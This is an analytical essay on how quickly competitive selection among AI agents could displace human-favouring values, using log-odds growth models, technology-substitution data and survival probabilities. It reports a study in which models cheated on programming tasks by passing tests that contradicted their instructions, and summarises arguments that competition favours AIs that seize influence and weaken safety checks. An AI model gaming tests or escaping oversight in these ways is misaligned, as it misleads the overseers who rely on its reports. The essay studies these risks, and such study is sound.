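# How fast AI selection could displace human values, and how fast people can respond

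## What value displacement is and why its speed matters

Value displacement is a fall in the share of AI systems whose values favour people. It can happen because systems with other values multiply faster, or because the values of existing systems change. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a small, steady difference in reproduction can turn a common trait into a rare one. Whether such a change in AI would take months or decades matters because developers and governments need time to notice a problem and correct it.

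Suppose a company uses two lines of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to buy supplies for its customers. Agents in the first line protect the customer by looking for hidden fees and asking before they commit to a long contract. Agents in the second line skip these checks and close slightly more orders per dollar of computing. Each month the company adds copies in line with orders closed, so the first line grows by 2% a month and the second by 5%. The first line starts with 900 agents and the second with 100. After a year, the first line still makes up 86% of the agents. In month 76, just over six years after the start, the second line overtakes it, even though nobody at the company decided to drop the checks. By then the first line has grown to about 4,050 agents, four and a half times its original size. These numbers are illustrative, since the growth rates of AI value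 traits are mostly unmeasured.

The habit of checking is a *value trait*, a lasting disposition of an AI system that its copies or successors tend to keep. Putting users' interests first is another example. A *carrier* is anything that holds a value trait and can grow in number or resources. The carriers here are two lines of agents, but a firm or an investment fund can also be one. A trait's *share* is the fraction of a stated total that its carriers hold, and a share below one half is *minority status*. As the first line shows, a carrier can reach minority status while its numbers rise every month.

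A *generation* is one round of copying in which carriers can pass on variation and selection can act on it. In the example it lasts a month; for other carriers it could be an hour or a year. The *growth advantage*, written *s*, is the difference between two carriers' logarithmic growth rates. For the two lines it is ln 1.05 − ln 1.02, or about 0.029 per generation and 0.35 per year. The *response lag*, written *L*, is the time from the first detectable sign of displacement until a countermeasure changes growth rates. If a company spots the trend in January, announces a policy in February and alters its copying rule in November, its lag is ten months, because the announcement alone did not change growth rates.

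### What natural selection needs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin proposed three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants must spread more successfully than others. Each condition has a fairly specific meaning for AI systems, and the quality of the evidence varies between them.

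Variation is the easiest to show. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 model versions from six families on the same 20 small programming tasks, with and without pressure to succeed. In every task, one of the five automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass all five only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated this way in all 60 of its attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The model version accounted for 44% of the variation in cheating, and the task and the pressure together for about 5%. The tendency to cheat therefore looks like a trait of the model, although cheating on toy programming tasks is only a rough stand-in for how a system treats its users' interests.

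When an operator starts another copy of a model, the copy has the same parameters as the original, so the trait passes on intact. When a developer releases a successor, much less carries over. Ozer and colleagues found that model family accounted for 31% of the differences between versions. When they excluded seven versions carried over from an earlier experiment, the figure fell to 25%, which could have been due to chance. All six versions of Kimi, a family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cheated in 78% to 95% of attempts. In the Claude family, Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts, but the next release, Opus 5, cheated in only 2%. Results like Claude's weaken arguments that assume AI traits are reliably inherited, because a developer can apparently lose a trait, or deliberately remove it, in a single release.

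The definition of displacement has two halves because a population can change in two ways. Lo and Zhao (2026) distinguish them in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In the first kind of population, each individual's behaviour is fixed, and the better-adapted become more common. In the second, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. A model line that a developer retrains is closer to the second kind. Its values can shift in either direction without any rival outgrowing it.

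Unequal reproduction is the condition with the least evidence. AI systems mostly do not reproduce by themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, ban or copy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the selective pressure on AI so far to users' demands. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call such cases "breeder" scenarios, because people set the criteria and control reproduction. They contrast these with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. The purchasing company is a breeder that selects for closed orders and unintentionally gets fewer checks as well.

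When a breeder changes what it rewards, a different trait spreads. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show this in *Alignment by Socialization* with a model of copied agents that choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, and only those that take the rewarded action multiply. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. A line whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded. The line that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct, matching how often the environment rewards each.

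Their formula also implies that a line that splits its copies 90 to 10 falls behind the 80-to-20 line by about 0.044 per generation, so the more rule-abiding line wins in this environment. In a test environment that rewards only the task, the growth advantage reverses, to about 0.118 per generation in favour of the 90-to-10 line. These figures come from a model in which an unrewarded copy leaves no successors, and real copying rules are seldom that harsh. Still, whether *s* is positive or negative in any real setting is an open question. Anyone who argues that selection works against human-favouring values has to specify what the environment rewards.

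### A majority of what?

A share means little unless the total is specified, which could be running agents, compute, capital or decisions. In the purchasing example, the first line starts with 90% of the agents. Suppose each agent in the second line runs on a larger model that uses ten times as much compute. The first line then starts with only 47% of the compute. If the company also gives its largest accounts to the second line, those 100 agents may control most of the money. But if every big contract needs approval from a first-line agent, the first line keeps the final say over the most important decisions, however few agents it has left.

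The available data seldom measure the total across all agents in use. Ozer and colleagues report that the average version released in the first half of 2026 cheated in 74% of attempts, compared with 45% for versions released from July onward. That is good news about new releases, but the study counts each version once, whether customers run it a thousand times a day or a billion, so it doesn't show whether the share of honest *agents* rose or fell.

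A second complication is that whether people or AI systems are acting is a separate question from whether the values they act on favour humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. Its economic measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. All of these track how much people do and decide. If AI agents ran an investment fund entirely by themselves and faithfully served its human investors, such measures would worsen without any value displacement.

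Human values can also be displaced while people still hold every job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued, human values lose ground.

### The claim that selection outruns intervention

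In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an article in TIME magazine, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition selects for AIs with undesirable traits. He describes a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend money. Oversight loosens as months pass without an error. Rivals that restrict their AIs more fall behind, which pushes the executive to hand over more. Hendrycks expects AIs that gain influence and make money to replace AIs that act within narrower limits, even where this means weaker safety measures. He gives recommendation algorithms as a present-day example, since platforms keep and refine the versions that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest.

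The argument about speed rests on a comparison with biology. People need nine months to produce a new generation and some 20 years to raise and school it. Fruit flies breed much faster, and scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in such species in fewer than 10 generations. AIs, free of biological limits, could adapt faster still. Hendrycks concludes that regulation has to be proactive, because there may be no chance to repair a mistake afterwards. (One reply, *The Selfish Machine*, grants the danger on the condition that AIs come to reproduce autonomously, without human supervision.)

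Kulveit and colleagues make a different argument for a similar worry. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence through incremental progress, even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that schemes for power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because these systems need people to run. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. As AI takes over more of this work, these systems depend less on people and face less pressure to serve human interests. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to competitors that don't, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend their influence in others.

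Their "relative disempowerment" is close to minority status as defined above. People keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, and strong growth may hide the change. Speed matters to the argument in two ways. Regulators may adapt more slowly than firms deploy AI, and AI may speed up cultural change so much that societies lack time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" against harmful ideas. The thesis does not require AI systems to have bad values, since each system might do exactly what its owner asked, but it does require AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, counts it among the accounts that assume uninterrupted technological progress.

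Neither argument includes an estimate of a growth advantage or a response lag. Other proponents acknowledge this gap. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, want immediate regulation but write that any speculation about the timescale should be made with "restrained confidence". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the warning and ask for measurable thresholds, because without them a regulator cannot tell when an AI deployment calls for controls on replication.

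For the claim to hold, a trait must fall into the minority before a countermeasure takes effect. The time left after the first detectable sign must therefore be shorter than *L*, the response time. The time left is the number of generations remaining multiplied by the length of a generation, and the number of generations is inversely proportional to *s*, the advantage per generation. If the purchasing company notices the trend in month 16, when the first line has fallen from 90% to 85% of its agents, about 60 generations remain. With one generation a month, the company has five years, which is plenty of time if it needs one year to change its copying rule. If a generation lasted a day and the advantage per generation stayed the same, the company would have only 60 days, and its one-year response would take effect ten months too late.

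Shorter generations speed up displacement only if they bring more selection per year, as they do when the advantage per generation stays the same. If the company merely spreads its monthly additions over 30 daily ones, each day's advantage is a thirtieth of the monthly one, and the second line still overtakes the first in month 76. This also limits the fruit-fly comparison, because the number of generations alone doesn't determine the outcome. For the first line to fall from 90% to half in ten generations, the second line would have to multiply by a factor about 25% larger than the first line's in every generation. Some AI traits may give an advantage that large, but the comparison gives no reason to expect it.

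Late detection can do as much damage as fast copying. The company's monthly report would show both lines growing, so a manager who watched only the totals might see nothing wrong for years. If the company first noticed the problem at a share of 60%, it would have 14 months left, barely enough for its one-year response.

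## From a growth difference to a time

The purchasing company's second line of agents overtakes the first in month 76. That date depends only on the starting shares and the difference between the two growth rates. The same calculation works for any two carriers that grow at steady rates.

Call the size of the faster-growing type P and the size of the slower one Q, and let their logarithmic growth rates be a and b. After a time t, P has grown by a factor of e^(at) and Q by a factor of e^(bt). Their ratio is then

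P/Q = (P₀/Q₀) × e^((a−b)t)

where P₀ and Q₀ are the starting sizes. The only thing that matters about the two rates is their difference a − b, which is the growth advantage *s*. A boom in demand or a shortage of chips that affects both types equally leaves the ratio alone.

Now let p be the faster type's share of the total. The slower type has the remaining 1 − p, so P/Q is the same as p/(1−p). The natural logarithm of that fraction is the *log odds*, which mathematicians write as logit(p). It is zero at a share of one half, negative below and positive above. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

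logit(p) = logit(p₀) + st

which is a straight line with slope s. The time T that the faster type needs to get from share p₀ to share p₁ is therefore

T = [logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)] / s

The company's second line starts at 10%, where the log odds are −ln 9, or about −2.20. With *s* at 0.029 a month, the log odds reach zero after 2.20/0.029, or about 76 months. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same steps to predict how two cell lines will compete from their growth rates. The derivation requires that both cell lines grow exponentially and do not interact, and it also fails for AI systems when those conditions are not met.

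The result also has a form that describes the speed at each moment. Differentiating P/(P+Q) gives

dp/dt = s·p(1−p)

This is the two-type case of the *replicator equation*, a standard description of selection. In the general version, which Hofbauer and Sigmund survey in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003), each type's share grows at a rate equal to its own success minus the population's average. With two types, the average is pa + (1−p)b. Subtracting it from a leaves (1−p)(a−b), and multiplying by p gives the equation above. P and Q can be amounts of capital as well as headcounts, so the equation applies to a fund as well as to a line of agents. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives it for two kinds of trading behaviour, measured either by the number of traders or by the capital behind them.

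### How many generations it takes

A trait with 1% of the total has log odds of −ln 99, or about −4.6, so the climb from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/*s*. If *s* is 0.01 per generation, the faster type multiplies by about 1% more than the slower one each generation, and the climb takes about 460 generations. That is 460 years if a generation lasts a year, about 9 years if it lasts a week and about 15 months if it lasts a day.

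The table gives the number of generations until the faster type holds half the total. The values of *s* are illustrative.

| Advantage per generation (*s*) | Start at 0.01% | Start at 0.1% | Start at 1% | Start at 10% | Start at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,210 | 6,907 | 4,595 | 2,197 | 1,099 |
| 0.01 | 921 | 691 | 460 | 220 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 69 | 46 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

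The starting share matters much less than the advantage, *s*. A type that starts at 0.01% instead of 1% is a hundred times rarer but takes only twice as long. The extra time is its *seed penalty*. If *s* is a hundred times smaller, the type takes a hundred times as long. A forecaster who is unsure of *s* by a factor of ten is therefore unsure of the time by a factor of ten, even with a careful count of the rare systems.

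### Why the change looks slow and then sudden

With *s* at 0.01, the faster type takes 70 generations to go from 1% to 2%, but only four to go from 49% to 50%. Its advantage stays the same, but the factor p(1−p) in the replicator equation rises from 0.0099 at a share of 1% to 0.25 at one half. The share moves fastest in the middle because a rare type has few carriers to copy, and a very common type has few others left to displace. Of the 460 generations between 1% and 50%, the faster type spends 240 below 10%. If it starts at 0.01%, reaching 1% takes half of the total time needed to reach 50%.

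Extrapolating from percentages can easily overestimate how long a trait will take to reach a majority. If systems with an unwanted trait make up 2% of a company's agents in January and 3% ten months later, the trait's log odds have risen from −3.89 to −3.48, or 0.042 a month. At that pace, it reaches one half in about seven years. Assuming a steady rise of one percentage point every ten months would give 39 years.

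Virologists routinely run the formula backwards like this. *A recurrent adaptive mutation in the transmembrane 2B protein*, a study of an insect virus, took the difference between the log odds of a mutation's share at two times and divided it by the number of generations in between. The method needs precise shares, because at low shares a rounding error can be larger than the real change. If the company's real figures were 2.4% and 2.6%, they would also round to 2% and 3%, but the implied wait would be 37 years instead of seven.

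Growing totals, like those in the company's monthly reports, also make the change harder to see. As long as b is above zero but below a, the slower type grows while losing share, sometimes for decades. For example, according to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, natural rubber consumption grew by 3% to 4% a year for more than two decades from 1950, in line with its historical rate. Synthetic rubber grew by 8% a year. A plantation owner would have seen sales roughly double in 20 years, while synthetic output grew to more than four times its size.

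In Japan, soap and synthetic detergents both grew between 1950 and 1957 while competing for the same customers (Peterka 1977, *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*). Peterka notes that this can happen only while demand grows fast enough. If the total is fixed, for example because a company has a set number of chips, any share one type gains is an absolute loss for the other, which is much easier to notice.

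### From generations to years

The calendar time depends on the advantage per year, which is the advantage per generation multiplied by the number of generations in a year. The main mistake in the conversion is to overlook that the advantage per generation can change when generations get shorter, as it did when the purchasing company split its monthly additions into daily ones.

Whether the advantage per round shrinks as rounds become more frequent depends on where the advantage comes from. Suppose an operator tests all its agents before each round of copying and copies the best performers. Each round then selects anew, and if every test favours the same trait equally, weekly rounds displace its rival 52 times as fast as yearly ones. If a line of agents instead grows because it earns more money per dollar of computing and its owner reinvests the earnings, reinvesting every day rather than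 every year mostly divides the same gain into smaller steps. Many real cases probably lie in between. If a company moved from weekly to daily rounds and the advantage per round fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the climb from 1% to 50% would take two and a half years. It would take nine years with the original weekly rounds, and 15 months with daily rounds if the advantage stayed at 0.01.

*On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) criticises biologists' habit of dividing one growth rate by another when the formula calls for subtracting them. The ratio alone does not determine how long the faster line takes to spread. If two AI lines grow at logarithmic rates of 0.02 and 0.01 a month, the faster one takes 460 months to go from 1% to 50% of the total. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.1, it takes 46 months, even though the ratio is the same.

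Chevin checked nine articles that measured fitness in continuous time. Six gave only ratios, so a reader could not recover the selection coefficient, the biologists' name for *s*. He calculated that the ratio overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44 for organisms that reproduce by splitting in two. The insect virus study, published 15 years later, still used a ratio for one of its two estimates.

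Epidemiologists measure growth advantage in calendar time first. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* estimated the advantage per unit of time from the lineages' changing shares, then multiplied it by the average time between infections to get the advantage per generation. The same order would suit AI systems, where the length of a generation is often debatable, because reliable shares at two dates are enough to estimate the advantage per year.

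### When the advantage is not constant

So far *s* has been fixed. When it varies over time, the change in the log odds is the sum of its values, so the end point depends on the average. If the purchasing company deletes a quarter of the second line's agents every December, the deletions take 0.29 off the log odds each year, while the faster growth adds 0.35. The net advantage is only 0.06 a year, so the second line needs more than 30 years to overtake the first instead of six. If the company deletes 30% each time, the average turns slightly negative and the second line never catches up, even though it grows faster in every month of the year but one. For competing technologies, Peterka likewise found that the average advantage is a good approximation as long as the actual advantage doesn't vary too drastically.

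Random variation makes a date less certain, but it doesn't remove the trend. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, prove that when growth fluctuates from one generation to the next, the expected time for a growth-optimal type to overtake another is at least as long as the time the formula gives. They also simulate a population of AI systems after people stop restricting which ones may replicate. Each system sometimes acts to help people, which slows its own growth, and sometimes acts only to replicate. Selection favours helpful behaviour while the restrictions last, but favours less of it once they end.

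In the three simulated cases, selection eventually reduces the helpful share of actions to 48%, 38% and 20%. But with 50 AI generations to one human generation, the share still averages at least 87% during the first human generation after the restrictions end. The population typically needs 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to its final level. That would take between 20 months and six years at one generation a day, or many centuries at one a year, as long as the formula's slowest cases. These numbers come from a model with assumed parameters and depend heavily on the generation length chosen, but they illustrate how a population can look well behaved long after the conditions that kept it that way have ended.

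The advantage also fades if the slower type learns and becomes more like its rival, as Lo and Zhao show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Suppose the advantage starts at 0.05 per generation and falls by a tenth each generation. All future gains then add up to 0.5 in log odds, which raises a type's share from 1% to 1.6% at most. Whether the slower type's trait survives depends on what that type learns. If the agents that check contracts find a quicker way to check, the trait survives. If they catch up by dropping the checks, their line keeps its share but loses the trait, which is value displacement by the other route.

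#### An advantage that depends on the share

Agents that exploit trusting partners may do well while they are rare but badly once they mostly meet each other, in which case their advantage falls as their share rises. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* has a model in which this advantage declines linearly and the population can settle where the advantage reaches zero. With an illustrative advantage of 0.02 − 0.05p, the share would level off at 40%. Someone who measured *s* at a share of 1% and assumed it was constant would wrongly predict a majority in about 235 generations.

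The opposite can happen when a type's advantage grows as it becomes more common. A negotiating protocol, for instance, is worth more to an agent when many others use it. If the advantage is −0.01 + 0.05p, where p is the type's share, the type dies out when it starts below 20% and takes over when it starts above. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this "bistability" and the threshold an "invasion barrier". They show that, except where neither type has any advantage, their two-type game allows only three outcomes: one type takes over from any start, both coexist, or the winner depends on the starting shares. A steady growth difference always leads to the first outcome, so assuming one means assuming a takeover.

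However, knowing where selection ends is not enough to estimate when it will get there, which would require a measured advantage. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants and imitate those whose assistants perform better. The researchers set the strength of selection to a conventional moderate value rather than measuring it. They describe their analysis as a guide to which strategies selection favours, not to how long a real deployment would take to reach them.

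#### More than two types

With many types, the log of the ratio between any two of them still changes linearly over time, provided each keeps a constant growth rate. A human-favouring type can lose its majority without any single rival gaining one. If ten rivals each start at 0.1% and each has an advantage of 0.01, the incumbent falls to half after the usual 460 generations. Each rival then has only 5%, so a regulator looking only for a dominant competitor would not find one.

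Differences among the rivals also make early estimates of their growth rate too low. Suppose that rivals start with a 1% share in total, of which 0.9 percentage points have an advantage of 0.01 and 0.1 points have an advantage of 0.03. At their average starting advantage of 0.012, they would take the majority after about 383 generations. They actually take it after about 227, because the faster rivals soon make up most of the group and raise its average. Anyone who measures a single growth rate for all unwanted traits may therefore think there is much more time than there is.

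### Seventeen technological substitutions

In the best-known test of this curve outside biology, *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) fitted it to 17 cases in which a new product or process replaced an old one. The paper measured speed by the "takeover time", the time the newcomer needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The log odds go from −2.2 to 2.2 over that time, so the takeover time is 4.4/s, with *s* per year. This is within 5% of the time from 1% to 50%, which makes the two easy to compare.

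Peterka and Fleck (1978) reprint the full list of takeover times in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. The times range from 58 years, for both synthetic rubber and synthetic fibres, to 8.25 years, for detergents in Japan, and the median is 26 years. Seven of the cases follow, with the advantage that each takeover time implies.

| New for old | Takeover time (years) | Year of equal shares | Implied *s* per year |
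|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 0.08 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 | 0.08 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc pigments | 26 | 1949 | 0.17 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 0.23 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 0.42 |
| Detergent for soap in Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | 0.53 |

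The purchasing company's advantage of 0.35 a year gives a takeover time of just under 13 years, which would be fast for an industrial technology but not unprecedented. An AI trait with an advantage of 0.01 per generation and one generation a week would spread about as fast as Japanese detergents did. To go from 1% to 50% in a single year, a trait would need an advantage of 4.6 a year, almost nine times that of the fastest case on the list.

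Peterka writes that the log odds followed straight lines with "extraordinary precision" in a wide range of cases, and he offers an explanation. If producers grow by reinvesting their profits, a technology's growth rate is the price minus the unit cost, divided by the capital needed to add one unit of yearly output. When two technologies sell at the same price and need the same capital, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price. What remains is

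*s* = (difference in unit cost) / (capital per unit of yearly output)

Suppose a new process saves $1 a tonne and each extra tonne of yearly capacity costs $20. Then *s* is 0.05 a year and the takeover takes 88 years. Prices and total sales may vary widely during that time without affecting the shares, which would explain why shares change much more regularly than output does.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Fisher and Pry listed only newcomers that were winning. Peterka mentions the airship, which lost to the aeroplane. One of the 17 substitutions, plastics for metal in cars, had its midpoint in 1981, ten years after the article appeared, so that date was a forecast. The critical parameters in Fleck's theory of market penetration can be measured only after a technology has begun to spread, which is a weakness for any attempt to predict AI displacement.

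Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in the summary volume of the same study, ran a larger test on about 300 cases from energy markets. They found that an energy source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which implies an advantage of just under 0.05 a year. Using only data from 1900 to 1920, they reproduced the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas over a much longer period. The error for natural gas was about 7% at the end, some 50 years later.

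But none of the world's energy sources reached 100%. They peaked at 60% to 70% because the next source was already growing, so modeling them required a version of the two-type curve with many competitors. The trend in the first few percent could also mislead. Marchetti and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the growth of natural gas in West Germany, because fast early growth usually slows at a share of 2% or 3% and the German curve had not yet slowed. This is a problem for early warning, which has to rely on those first few percent.

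Rubber departed from the curve twice. During the Second World War, a large effort to promote synthetic rubber produced the main outliers in Fisher and Pry's data. The second departure was a "dramatic reversal" that UNIDO dates to 1950, when the Korean War, high natural rubber prices and American stockpiling coincided with technical improvements to the main synthetic. So the advantage was not constant, partly because of government action.

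The second departure came near the end of the curve. Fisher and Pry's figures for the United States imply a synthetic share of about 83% by 1977. *Natural rubber has a future after all* reports that synthetic rubber had two thirds of the world market in the late 1970s, and that natural rubber's remaining share might be permanent. The two markets differ, and UNIDO's growth rates for the years after 1950 already imply an advantage for synthetics of only about 0.04 a year, half the American figure. But a slower advance alone would still have taken natural rubber close to zero eventually, so a lasting third of the market would mean that synthetics had lost their advantage before the substitution was complete.

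## Rarity, chance and learning

The 17 newcomers on Fisher and Pry's list had all caught on before anyone drew their curves. Many variants with a real advantage never catch on, because a type with only a few carriers can die out by chance. The formula for T leaves this out because it assumes that a type's share changes smoothly, which is reasonable when the type has thousands of carriers but not when it has only one.

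In 1922 the geneticist R. A. Fisher (a different Fisher from Pry's co-author) studied the fate of a single new variant. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) retraces his argument. It assumes a population of constant size, where a carrier of the ordinary variant leaves one copy on average and a carrier of the new variant leaves 1 + s, with s being the new variant's advantage. The actual number varies by chance, and Fisher assumed that it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often something happens when it has many independent but unlikely opportunities. With an advantage of 10%, the first carrier leaves no copies in a third of cases, and otherwise the line can still die out in any later generation.

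J. B. S. Haldane worked out the overall odds. Call the chance of lasting survival u. A line dies out only if the line of every one of its copies dies out, and with Poisson numbers this means

1 − u = e^(−(1+s)u)

When s is small, the solution is close to u = 2s, so a variant with a 1% advantage survives about one time in 50. For a 10% advantage, this approximation gives 20% and the exact equation gives 17.6%, so even a variant this good disappears more than four times in five. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (Viljoen, de Villiers and colleagues, 2019) tested the approximation by simulating a single new variant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each setting. The survival rate followed 2s for small advantages but fell below it for larger ones, staying close to the curve 1 − e^(−2s), which never exceeds one.

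The variants that survive spread faster than the formula for T predicts. Averaged over all attempts, a variant's numbers grow by a factor of e^(st). If only a fraction 2s of the attempts survive, the survivors account for all of that growth, so each grows as if it had started with 1/(2s) copies instead of one. For a single copy among a million with *s* at 0.01, the formula gives about 1,380 generations to reach half the population, but a survivor typically needs roughly 1,000. Chance makes takeovers rarer but faster, so an early count of a new trait that has already lasted a while will tend to overstate its long-run growth.

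A variant's chance of surviving also depends on how agents are copied. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general survival probability as 2s divided by the variance in the number of copies that a carrier leaves. In Fisher's case that variance is about one. Suppose an operator instead tests its agents every round, makes ten copies of each agent in the best tenth and deletes the others. If the test results are mostly noise, the variance is 9, and a variant with a 1% advantage survives about once in 450 attempts instead of once in 50.

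All of this assumes that the total number of agents stays constant. The purchasing company adds copies of both lines every month and never deletes an agent, so even a lone agent of the second line would be safe. In a fast-growing market, a variant can survive with no advantage because the average line is also growing.

### Launching many copies at once

A developer that releases a new model starts with many copies. If they survive or disappear independently, the chance that all n copies disappear is (1 − 2s)^n. With *s* at 0.01, that is 98% for one copy, 13% for 100 and about one in 600 million for 1,000. *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, a study of early HIV infection, treats a favoured variant as certain to spread once it has more than 1/s copies. A commercial launch usually exceeds that number on its first day, and the smooth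 formula then works well.

Small pilots can hide a trait's ability to spread. Mutators, strains that mutate unusually often, tend to die out in laboratory experiments when they start rare and to win when they start common. In the simulations of *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, each copy had the same chance of taking over, about 0.056%, at every starting share, so the mutators' advantage did not depend on their share. At those odds, a mutator needs roughly 1,800 starting copies before a takeover becomes the more likely result, and an experimenter who runs one or two trials from a low start will nearly always see it vanish. A company that tries out an agent in a handful of small pilots could likewise see a trait disappear each time, conclude that selection works against it, and then see it spread after a full launch.

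The weak point of the calculation for AI is its assumption that copies survive or fail independently. Copies of one model share their parameters and often their data centres, so a single fault or decision can remove a whole version rather than one copy. When a company withdraws a version, it removes every copy, whether customers were running a hundred or a million.

Data on open models give a rough idea of how many versions lead to no further models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. One language model from IBM had 18 direct descendants, and only two of these had descendants of their own. Thirteen of the 18 were compressed copies, which seldom lead to further models, so two out of the five retrained versions is probably the fairer figure.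 Both figures count descendants rather than users, and a model with no descendants may still run on thousands of machines.

The same data suggest that losing one version often matters little. Laufer and colleagues found that models resemble their siblings more than their parent, the reverse of what random mutation should produce, because developers who retrain the same parent tend to change it in the same direction. The listed task differed between parent and child in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. Licences and languages also drifted in consistent directions. These are labels on a web page, not values, but if many developers independently make the same change to a value trait, it gets a new chance to survive each time. If each attempt has a 2% chance of survival, 35 independent attempts give the trait slightly better than even odds of lasting. Chance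 losses therefore only delay a trait if similar variants keep appearing.

### What rarity costs under selection alone

A type that escapes early extinction still has to spread. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao study how types spread after a sudden change in what the environment rewards. They use the same kind of model as Brennan and colleagues, in which a line grows fastest if it splits its copies between two actions in the same proportions as the environment rewards them.

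In their main example, the first action used to pay off 40% of the time and from now on pays off 60% of the time. One system in 10,000 already splits its copies 60 to 40. All the others still split them 40 to 60. The adapted line has an advantage, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, of

Δ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

per generation. They prove that when the adapted line's starting share q₀ is small, the expected time to adapt grows as

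ln(1/q₀)/Δ

In its exact form, the seed penalty adds 28 generations each time the starting share falls by a factor of ten. If the starting share is zero, the population never adapts, because selection can only multiply what is already there.

Lo and Zhao measure progress by how much growth the population loses in each generation because it splits its copies wrongly. Close to the best split, this loss rises with the square of the error, so cutting the loss to 1% of its starting value means cutting the error to a tenth. Under selection alone, that requires the adapted line to reach 90% of the population. The log-odds formula gives 114 generations to reach one half and another 27 to reach 90%, or 141 in total. The average in 200,000 simulated histories was about 145, so the formula slightly underestimates the time.

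### What learning and search change

Lo and Zhao compare this process, which they call Darwinian, with two others. In the Lamarckian version, the maladapted line also learns. Each generation it closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its copies inherit the improvement. In the agent-directed version, the line first tries variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and the line then learns as before.

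The table gives the average number of generations until the lost growth falls to a given fraction of its starting value. The starting share is 0.01% and Δ is 0.081 throughout.

| Remaining loss | Selection only | With inherited learning | With search, 1 variant | With search, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

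In the middle column, a line that closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation has about 10% of the gap (0.9²²) left after 22 generations, and 1% of the loss. There is no seed penalty, because a population can learn a behaviour that none of its members had at the outset, so the starting share does not enter the calculation.

This makes the rarity of an unwanted trait less reassuring. If the purchasing company retrains its first line on completed orders, and agents that skip the checks complete more of them, the whole line can drift towards skipping checks without any influence from the second line. An audit that counts only how many agents already skip the checks would miss this. Rarity doesn't have to slow repair either. A developer that knows what it wants to restore can retrain the existing line instead of waiting for a few well-behaved systems to outgrow the rest.

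Slow learning can make a population adapt more slowly than it would with no learning. When the maladapted line closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations to cut the loss to 1%, compared with 145 under selection alone. As described earlier, the adapted line's advantage fades as the two lines grow more alike. Its total future gain is only about 4 in log odds, which raises its share of the population from 0.01% to around 0.6%, so nearly all the adaptation has to come from the slow learner. By Lo and Zhao's condition, learning in this example beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

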